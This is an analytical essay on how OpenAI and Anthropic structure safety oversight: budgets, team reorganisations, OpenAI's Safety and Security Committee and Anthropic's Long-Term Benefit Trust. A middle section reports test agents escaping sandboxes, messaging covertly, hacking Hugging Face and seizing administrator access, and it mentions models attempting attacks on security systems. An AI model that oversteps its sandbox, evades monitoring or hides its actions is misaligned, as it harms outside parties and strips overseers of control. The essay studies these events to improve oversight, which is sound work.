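Cutting a safety unit's budget is less visible than dismissing its head. The unit still exists and nobody has overruled it, but it runs fewer tests and has less time to look for problems. For example, OpenAI staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch, according to sources who spoke to Fortune (2024).

OpenAI made the best-known promise of resources to a safety team in July 2023, when it set up Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, complaining that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed the team the same week.

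Outsiders could not easily check whether OpenAI was keeping the pledge, and the team could not enforce it. The pledge also covered 20% of a fixed amount, which made it less generous than it sounded. If a company's computing power triples every year, 20% of today's total is about 7% of next year's and less than 1% of the total three years from now. A reserved fund like Caputo's could similarly cover a shrinking share of the testing needed if the cost of testing grows with the models. A share of each year's total would keep up, but it would make the safety unit's budget depend on the company's growth, which Caputo wanted to avoid. A company could promise the larger of a fixed minimum and a share of its current computing power.

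If a developer can release a model unless its safety unit objects, managers can make an objection less likely by withholding computing power from the unit. If the unit must certify the model first, withholding computing power delays the launch, so managers have a reason to provide it. Requiring certification therefore protects the unit's budget without a separate fund, but only if the unit can decide for itself that its tests are incomplete and managers cannot set a deadline after which approval becomes automatic.

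Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership is responsible for resourcing safety work. Anthropic's arrangement is better because its Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for ensuring that the work has enough resources, but the company's policy does not give the officer a budget that others cannot cut.

### The power to reorganise

Protecting safety staff from dismissal does not help if the company can abolish their unit and move them all to other jobs. Caputo's remedies do not directly cover such a reorganisation, and OpenAI has often reorganised its safety teams since 2024.

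OpenAI described closing its Superalignment team as "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts". In October 2024 it disbanded the AGI Readiness team, led by Miles Brundage. Fortune reported that the company was moving the team's members to other teams. OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. That team's former leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's chief futurist and resigned that July, according to Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left*.

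Many safety staff left voluntarily. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that about 16 of some 30 people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) safety remained. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* quotes him as saying that the departures were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". This is one former employee's count, and some people would have left anyway. But losing half of a team can harm safety work as much as formally closing the team.

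In July 2026, OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain became interim head, reporting to Glaese. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) describes the change as an attempt to combine safety and research. There is now less separation than before, because the people who assess models work under an executive who is also responsible for research. However, Glaese's background as head of alignment may make her more sympathetic to safety concerns than another research executive.

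A month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February to lead the team, would now focus on AI that improves itself, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. The reported reason was "streamlining" (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*).

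OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team. It told Constantin, for *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), that it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. The two accounts agree that different senior people are now responsible for different risks, but disagree about whether those people still make up a Preparedness team.

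Constantin argued that no single team now had a full view of the risks, and said that nobody appeared to have lost a job. If so, a ban on dismissing safety staff would not have applied. OpenAI's framework didn't prevent the change either. Under the published rules, the Safety Advisory Group still receives the test results, so it may still see all the risks together, but it advises and does not run the tests.

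A developer could make the unit harder to reorganise by writing its duties, minimum size and reporting line into the company's safety framework, and by requiring the board to approve any change to them and publish its reasons. It could also bar itself from reorganising the unit while a model is under review. The company could still fix an arrangement that was not working, but not in the weeks before an important launch.

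### The case for integration

OpenAI has a serious argument for putting safety staff close to the people who build models. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told staff in July 2026 that much faster model training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, he said safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

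Developers have to build many safeguards into a model during training. A separate unit that first sees the model when it is finished can reject it or ask for filters around it, but can no longer change its training. By then, the company has also spent most of the money and may have promised the model to customers.

OpenAI's Astra model is an example of what safety staff can achieve during development. OpenAI reported that in tests Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, researchers gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI credits work that began at the earliest stage of training and included more careful grading during reinforcement learning.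 Outside inspectors could not easily have done this work, although they could have measured its results.

OpenAI paused work on Astra in August, within weeks of deciding to combine safety with research. The pause is evidence against the idea that an integrated safety team will always give way to commercial interests. But the company had just had an embarrassing security incident, and its own framework required safeguards for a model this dangerous. The pause is therefore weaker evidence of what the same team would do about a less obvious risk that only insiders knew about.

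A separate unit can also become isolated. Researchers may stop mentioning early worries to people they regard as inspectors, and staff who no longer build models gradually lose the skills they need to test them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the unit would keep formal authority but lose the information that gives it real authority. Separation also did not help the Superalignment team much without control over resources. The team had its own research programme, but its leader still felt that he was fighting the company for computing power.

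### Which tasks need closeness and which need distance

The argument for integration is stronger for work that makes models safer than for deciding whether they are safe enough. People who have spent a year building a safeguard want it to work, but they may also know its flaws best. A certifier therefore needs to hear from them without letting them decide whether the model is safe enough.

| Task | Where it fits best | Main reason |
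|---|---|---|
| Designing safeguards and safer training methods | With the builders | The work has to change the model during development |
| Developing and running tests | Mostly with the builders, with separate staff repeating the important ones | Good tests need detailed knowledge of the model, but builders can stop looking too soon |
| Proposing danger thresholds | Jointly | Builders know what is coming, while separate staff have less reason to set the limit conveniently high |
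| Finding whether a model meets the rules | Separate unit | A refusal costs the business money |
| Investigating serious incidents | Separate unit with full access | The findings may embarrass the people who built or approved the system |

A developer could keep most of its safety researchers in research teams and give a much smaller unit the power to certify models. This would preserve most of what Chen wants from integration. OpenAI's July reorganisation instead moved safety teams as a group, and Chen's public explanation gives no reason why final assessors, too, should report to research.

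A separate certifying unit needs people good enough to challenge the builders, and such people are scarce. If the unit has too few, it may approve whatever the research teams send. Moving staff between the two sides would keep their skills current, but those who expected to return to research might avoid antagonizing people there. A rule that certifiers cannot judge a model they helped to build, or join its team soon after judging it, would reduce this problem while still allowing some movement.

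### Risk officers in American banks

Banks have had a similar problem for longer, because their risk officers have to restrain the traders and lenders who bring in money. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied more than 70 of the largest listed US bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010 and built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. The index covers whether the chief risk officer was an executive officer and among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covers the banking experience of the board's risk committee and how often the committee met.

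Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and performed better. They also had lower tail risk, which the study measures as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 12 days). Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was followed by lower tail risk and a higher return on assets the next.

These results do not prove that stronger risk officers made the banks safer, because nobody assigned strong risk officers to banks at random. A cautious bank may both pay its risk officer well and avoid dangerous loans. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of constant differences between banks, such as a long-standing conservative culture, but it does not rule out that a new chief executive promoted the risk officer and cut back on risky lending in the same year.

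The index also measures the officer's status more than their independence from management. A chief risk officer who is a highly paid top executive scores well even if the chief executive can dismiss them. The study therefore supports giving safety officers seniority, but it does not show whether separate appointments or budgets would add to the effect.

A bank's risk officer who stops a bad loan usually saves the bank money, so the chief executive has some reason to listen. But an AI developer's safety unit may have to stop a launch that would be profitable for the developer and harmful mainly to other people, and seniority alone may not be enough to stop it.

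## Approval rights over model releases: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a small group of part-time directors, can hold back a model even if the chief executive wants to release it. A bank's risk officer, by contrast, has to persuade the chief executive to turn down a profitable deal. OpenAI has also described the committee's power in formal commitments to two state attorneys general, which makes it harder for the company to withdraw that power.

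### How a model reaches the committee

Before OpenAI releases a model, research and safety staff test it, and the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation to the chief executive or a deputy, who can reject the recommendation. Company leaders also brief the Safety and Security Committee on the safety tests before major releases, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), and the committee can delay a release until they have dealt with its concerns.

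| Step | Who supplies the information | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Research and safety staff | No one has a formal veto |
| Safety Advisory Group | The staff who ran the tests | No one, because the group only recommends |
| Company leadership | The Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a designated deputy |
| Safety and Security Committee | Company leaders, with some direct contact with safety staff | The committee |

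The committee is the only body in this chain that does not answer to the chief executive, but it sees the evidence last. It also depends on information from people the chief executive controls, a weakness Caputo saw in the full board. Its regular contact with safety staff helps a little, because a worried tester can raise something the executives left out.

### From advice to approval

OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the month it closed its Superalignment team. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five senior employees also sat on it, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and security. Altman and people who worked under him therefore held six of the nine original seats. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was a 90-day review of the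 company's safety processes.

That review led to a different committee in September 2024. Altman left, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. The committee approved the criteria for launching models and could delay a release. OpenAI wrote that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", which left unclear whether it could delay one by itself.

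None of the committee's four members was an OpenAI executive, so it was now separate from management. But the board had created the committee and could presumably have changed its powers at any meeting, though this became harder in October 2025.

### The terms of the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI wanted a corporate structure that would make it easier to raise money, and its first plan, from December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say in the plan because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes how OpenAI changed its plan after the two offices intervened. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation,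 controls a new public benefit corporation (PBC) that runs the business.

The two states obtained commitments in return for not objecting. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) allows only the Foundation to appoint the PBC's directors. On safety and security matters, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and not the financial interests of stockholders, which directors of an ordinary PBC would weigh.

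The committee belongs to the Foundation, whose contract with the PBC gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair cannot be a PBC director but can attend all the PBC board's meetings. The chair also receives any safety information the board receives, although this adds little if executives have not told the board about a problem. Delaware's terms are nearly the same. Both states also required that, within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the chair, not serve on the PBC's board.

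The committee can halt a release even if the model is within the risk thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework. This partly solves the problem of a developer loosening its rules just before a launch, because the committee could still halt the release. However, the memorandum does not require the committee to halt a release when a model is over a threshold.

The rule about the mission has a similar gap. A director who ignores stockholders could still approve a release for the sake of the mission, believing that a delay would let a less careful rival build AGI first. OpenAI also has not explained publicly which decisions count as safety and security matters. For example, if a new training method made a model cheaper to run but harder to monitor, executives could treat choosing it as an ordinary technical decision. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) pointed out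 that OpenAI has not published a September 2024 document that sets out some of the committee's powers.

Even so, these commitments are harder to undo than an internal policy. OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without California's written consent, and a court can hear disputes about it, whereas courts stay out of disputes between a company's departments. The committee's own powers are less protected, because the Foundation has to tell California in advance about any material change to them but does not need permission.

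### Two formal requests for delay

O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever held up a model, because its proceedings were confidential. Kolter said the restructuring largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

He later gave an answer in court, as a witness in *Musk v. Altman*. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes his testimony that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which had also delayed the model. He reported no pushback from the company.

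This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives. The informal delays may matter as much as the formal ones, because they suggest that OpenAI waits for the committee to finish, which certification would require.

OpenAI has not disclosed which models its Safety and Security Committee delayed, for how long or why. A three-day wait for another test would cost the company far less money than a three-month wait for a new safeguard. The lack of pushback from executives could mean that they respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything expensive. Outsiders learned about the delays only because Elon Musk had sued the company, so they would probably not know if the committee had backed down on another occasion.

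### Two boards with mostly the same members

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the restructuring's first year. If the Foundation considered removing a PBC director for neglecting safety, most voters would be judging a close colleague or themselves. The two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board would need votes from at least four of the other nine to form a majority.

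OpenAI has to give directors who sit on both boards yearly training in their duties to each. Training may help them notice a conflict of interest, but they still have to vote when they have one. In November 2025, all the committee's members except Kolter were also PBC directors. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined as directors in July 2026, sit on both boards. Not For Private Gain notes that both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

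Some directors have other financial ties. The *OpenAI Report Card* states that D'Angelo, one of the committee's original members, has a personal stake in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring. PBC directors must set aside such interests when making safety decisions, but the published terms do not require them to sell their shares.

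The Foundation also has a financial interest in launches. It received 26% of the PBC, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time and close to $200 billion by September 2026. If refusing a release lowered the PBC's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion that it could have spent on charity. It will also receive extra shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would require growth of about 17% a year. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the committee towards speed.

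Committee members also need time and expert help to question what executives tell them. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, although it had hired people for its charitable work. The Foundation did not yet have a chief executive either.

The Foundation has the legal means to get testers for the committee. Under the memorandum, the PBC must provide the people, models and research that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So if the committee has no testers of its own, it is most likely because the directors have not insisted on them. They may think the PBC's staff are good enough, even though those staff work for the company the committee is supposed to check.

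### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026, Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee. Christiano is a safety researcher who helped develop the technique of training AI models on human feedback. He does not sit on the PBC's board, so the Foundation now had its second separate director, about six weeks before the deadline. (California's text calls for a "current" director, which could mean that someone already on both boards had to give up a PBC seat. Delaware's does not, and even the critics behind the *OpenAI Report Card* accept that Christiano counts.)

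In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. He stressed that these numbers expressed his beliefs and did not come from a precise model. He argued that AI may soon automate AI research, which could make models improve very quickly. He also argued that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done.

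Christiano does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion", for instance by improving its safeguards, slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about the risks. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular.

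Christiano's appointment gives the committee another member who can question technical results without relying on an executive's explanation, but one director cannot repeat the company's tests. He also wrote that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", a standard that is hard to apply to a committee that keeps its proceedings confidential. Much of the danger he describes could develop inside a company before it seeks approval for a release.

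### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's tests of how well unreleased models could hack had already gone badly wrong that summer. The company ran the models as agents, which carry out long series of actions on their own, in closed environments called sandboxes. The sandboxes should have kept the agents off the internet and away from each other.

In May 2026, agents in separate sandboxes began exchanging messages on an improvised message board. Not For Private Gain reports that a team at OpenAI noticed but did not understand how serious this was. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not have to stop. On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI's repair inadvertently erased the message board, and testing resumed three days later. The agents then found another way to communicate.

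Over about two and a half days in July, roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. They ran code on its servers, stole credentials and copied private code. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI took a week to realise its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. It then announced this itself on 21 July. OpenAI had monitors that could read its models' reasoning, but it had not run them on these tests.

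OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised better-isolated test environments and more resources for stopping misbehaving agents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI also said that the Safety and Security Committee would oversee the company's investigation.

Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes or had any part in the decisions to continue testing, so the incident does not prove that the committee failed to act. If executives told it nothing, the main problem was its access to information. Its members would be much more at fault if they knew in June and let the tests continue.

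### Why a right over releases can miss dangerous tests

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during tests, not during a release. Staff decided on 27 June that the tests could continue, and the company resumed them on 7 July after a crash. If the committee's approval is needed only before a release, neither decision would have gone to it.

The committee's powers may be broader than that. Under the memorandum, it oversees safety processes for "model development and deployment", and its approval right covers the PBC's actions on safety and security. A lawyer could argue that restarting a test after agents have broken out of a sandbox is one of those actions. But the memorandum mentions a power to halt only releases. Without seeing the contract between the Foundation and the PBC, outsiders cannot tell how much the approval right covers.

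It would also be impractical for the committee to approve every test and training run, because a company runs these continuously and the committee has only a few part-time directors. Major model releases happen a few times a year on dates the company knows in advance, so it can send the committee a report and wait for a decision.

The versions in testing can also be more dangerous than the one that reaches the public. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI builds safeguards into the models it releases but deliberately leaves them out or removes them during experiments. This makes sense in some tests, because a model that refuses to hack will appear less capable than it is. But it means the most dangerous version of a model may run for months before the committee reviews a safer one.

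The committee could use its power over releases to influence testing, for example by refusing to approve the next model until OpenAI had repaired its sandboxes. That would give executives a strong reason to repair them, but the committee would first have to know about the problem, and by then the agents might already have attacked someone.

OpenAI could instead require the committee's approval for a few steps before release, such as testing a model with strong hacking skills and no safeguards, or resuming tests after agents have escaped. It could also require staff to report any escape to the committee within a day. Under these rules, the committee would have heard about the message board in May if staff had recognised it as an escape. OpenAI would also have needed the committee's approval for the restart in July. Because staff might not recognise an escape, the rules would need to cover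 suspected escapes as well as confirmed ones.

### What the attorneys general can demand

Under the memorandum, senior PBC managers must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to do so twice a year. OpenAI has to provide timely information for these meetings. The memorandum does not require anyone from the Safety and Security Committee to attend.

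The Foundation must also give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to certain changes, such as to the PBC's mission or to who controls it. The attorney general can hire experts to review these changes at the Foundation's expense. As with changes to the committee's powers, California has no veto over them.

California would generally have to go to court to block a decision by OpenAI. It could sue over a breach of the memorandum, which sets no fines, or use its powers over charities. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. Such a motive would be difficult to prove, because directors could say they approved the release for the sake of the mission, and records of their discussions are confidential.

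After the Hugging Face incident, other states relied on consumer protection law. A coalition demanded that OpenAI stop internal tests of the kind that had led to the attack until it could show it had them under control (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Alabama also issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's law against deceptive trade practices.

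### California's lawsuit

California sued both the Foundation and the PBC on 16 November 2026. In its complaint, the Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models, and that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give full details. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

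The case does not appear to rely on the memorandum. California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which would apply even if OpenAI had never signed the memorandum. The state's introduction to the case mentions neither the memorandum nor the committee, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the same two claims. The state could still use the memorandum as evidence. The complaint already quotes Christiano's warning about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which it attributes to "current and former employees of OpenAI".

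California may have made this choice because consumer protection law offers stronger remedies. The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would owe up to $400,000 between them, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted a million misled users, they would owe up to $5 billion. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made from the alleged misconduct.

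A court order could matter more than the money. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the state wants the court to make OpenAI develop and test its models safely. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says a judge could require better monitoring of agents, and he expects that the pretrial exchange of evidence could produce a fuller account of what happened. That account might include what the committee knew, unless the two sides settle first.

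OpenAI replied that California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the company said it had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and worked constructively with the attorney general. OpenAI also told Myrow that it had briefed the state several times and had found no other incident as severe.

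Models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, which supports OpenAI's claim about the industry but does not address the charge that OpenAI ignored warnings in its own tests. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

### The mission report and a possible share offering

The PBC must publish a report at least once a year showing its progress towards the mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring, and OpenAI had not yet published it when Not For Private Gain reviewed the company's compliance in September. The campaign asked OpenAI to include in the report how the committee had used its powers, what staff it had and when it had learned about the summer's incidents. The memorandum doesn't require these details, so OpenAI could comply with a report that barely mentions the committee.

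OpenAI is also reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. The Foundation could still keep control, because its right to appoint directors comes from a special class of shares that only its own board can give up. The committee's approval right is in a separate contract, and Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that this right will remain in force after the offering.

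Other shareholders can already remove PBC directors with a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the removal would need about 90% of the remaining votes. If new share sales reduced the Foundation's stake to 15%, it would need about 78%. The Foundation would still choose the replacements, but directors might become more reluctant to upset investors.

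A public listing could also make the committee's work more visible. Listed companies generally have to tell investors about major setbacks, so a long delay to an important model would be harder to keep confidential. But the months before the listing may be the hardest time to refuse a release. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees turned against a board that had put a large share sale at risk, and a refusal just before the company went public could threaten a much bigger payout.

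## Electing directors without owning shares: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, ahead of OpenAI. To protect safety from commercial pressure, it relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five people who own no shares in the company. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can hold back a particular model, whereas the Trust mainly chooses directors, who oversee the managers who decide on releases.

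A trustee who objects to a release has to work through other people. The trust's influence depends on how many directors it can choose and who can block its choices.

### The trustees

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares, describes the trustees as "financially disinterested" people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In late October, the trust had four trustees and one empty seat, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, who had joined that month, is a Harvard physicist.

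Anthropic (2026) wrote in its July announcement of Bernanke's appointment that trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. None of the four trustees sits on Anthropic's board. By contrast, the OpenAI Foundation has a large financial stake in the business it oversees, and most of the foundation's directors also sit on the business's board.

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic's chief executive therefore cannot get rid of a difficult trustee by waiting for a term to expire, as OpenAI's chief executive can with a member of its Safety Advisory Group. The drawback is that passive trustees would also choose their own replacements.

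Other rules may limit whom the trustees can choose. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), loops, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, pointed out in early October that neither the agreement governing the trust nor a separate voting agreement, to which the trust appeared to be a party, was public. Either document could contain such rules.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Judging by their careers, none of the four trustees is an AI safety researcher, whereas OpenAI's committee has Kolter and Christiano. This lack of expertise matters less for a body that picks directors than for one that judges test results, but trustees still need some understanding of the models to recognise when a director is being too lenient.

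### Five kinds of share

The trust's power comes from a single share, the only one in its class. Anthropic has five classes of shares, three of which carry votes but no right to profits.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the total on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
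| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of Class T directors | No |

The founders' 50.1% stays the same however many new shares Anthropic issues. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can normally decide. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cannot decide alone.

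If most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes generally follow the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favour a proposal, the Class F votes also split 60 to 40, so the Class A holders in effect decide the matter. But the filing warns that while the founders agree, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

The founders can decide a merger or a shareholder proposal, on which the trust has no vote, but they have no direct vote on the directors that the trust elects.

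### Seven seats on the board

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trust could elect a gradually increasing number of directors. The 2026 filing gives the trust "the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors", who make up a majority of the board's authorised seats, though one of those seats comes with a condition.

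According to an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, the trust elects three of Anthropic's seven directors and shareholders elect another three. The founders can choose all three shareholder-elected directors if they agree. The trust nominates the seventh director, but appointing or removing that person requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

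The founders hold this position partly because of the trust. Since the trust, which is made up of outsiders, chooses most of the directors, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company", which does not need an independent nominating committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), Anthropic used that exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee. This lets her help decide who fills the most important seat on the board.

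Just before the offering, the trust's directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. loops inferred by elimination that the trust had chosen Liddell. Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected, held the other occupied seats. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. If the trust's other three directors held the seats that the trust fills by itself, the empty seat was the seventh.

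### Who could stop a release

Suppose the chief executive wants to release a model and the trustees want to hold it back. Directors have legal duties to the company and need not obey whoever elected them, but suppose the three elected by the trust side with the trustees and the three elected by shareholders side with the chief executive. Stopping the release takes a majority of the board, so the trust's three directors could not do it alone.

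| Situation | Votes to stop | Votes to proceed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seventh director sides with the trust | 4 | 3 | The board can stop the release |
| The seventh director sides with the founders | 3 | 4 | The release goes ahead |
| The seventh seat is empty | 3 | 3 | The release goes ahead |
| The seventh seat is empty and one founder-backed director changes sides | 4 | 2 | The board can stop the release |

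Neither side can be sure of four votes, but the founders need only a tie, because management can release a model unless the board intervenes. A vacancy therefore helps the founders, and they can prolong one by withholding consent from the trust's nominees. There is no evidence that they did this after Kreps left, and loops blamed the trust for being slow, but a slow appointment hurts the trust more than the founders, whoever causes it.

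Before the offering, the chief executive could also break ties on the board, unless he had a conflict of interest. If Anthropic kept this rule in its new charter, a vacancy would let the founders' side pass its own motions as well as block the trust's.

The trust could replace its three directors if they sided with management, but it would still have only three reliable votes. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree with the directors would have to go to the effort of removing them, and "may not be able to remove a majority." To stop an imminent launch, the trustees would also have to learn of the problem, find new directors and seat them before the launch date.

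Dismissing the chief executive requires the same majority. The trust cannot do it directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) adds that the filing expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy.

The trust probably has its main influence earlier, when it chooses directors. It could appoint directors who are cautious about new models, just as a chief executive can fill a safety unit with optimists, and nobody would then have to remove anyone in the week before a launch. So far, it has mostly chosen experienced executives.

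### The trust's part in risk reports

Anthropic has also given the trust some powers that do not depend on directors. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an external review of one of the company's risk reports. The trust must approve the reviewers, and it also receives regular briefings. The reviews are probably more useful than the briefings, which the company's own staff presumably prepare.

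The trust comes closest to deciding on a release itself when a risk report relies heavily on the danger from rivals' models, because such a report needs the trust's approval. The trustees can withhold approval without the support of any board member.

However, because the board only has to consult the trust before amending the Responsible Scaling Policy, the three founder-backed directors and the seventh director could remove this veto. If the seventh seat were empty and the chief executive could still break ties, the three might be able to remove it alone. Anthropic would have to publish the change, which makes this harder than privately deciding to ignore the trust, but probably not hard enough to protect the trust when a great deal of money is at stake.

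The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, both elected by the trust. Narasimhan's experience is unusually relevant because he runs a large drug company, and drug companies cannot sell a medicine until a regulator approves it. But running that company takes up his time. Management can also approve most releases without the board.

The trust's most visible acts have been appointments, such as Narasimhan's in April 2026. These are weak evidence of what it would do in a dispute, because Anthropic's managers publicly welcomed Narasimhan. There is better evidence about OpenAI's committee, which has formally asked for delays.

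### Protection from investors and protection from founders

The strongest reason for Anthropic's structure is that ordinary shareholders can force a company to choose money over its mission. Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that the directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run the company. Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh other interests. At Anthropic, a bidder would also have to win over the founders, who control the shareholder vote.

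The founders' control protects safety as long as they are the ones who want restraint, because investors who wanted faster launches would find it very hard to replace them. The filing describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the company has accepted some costly delays.

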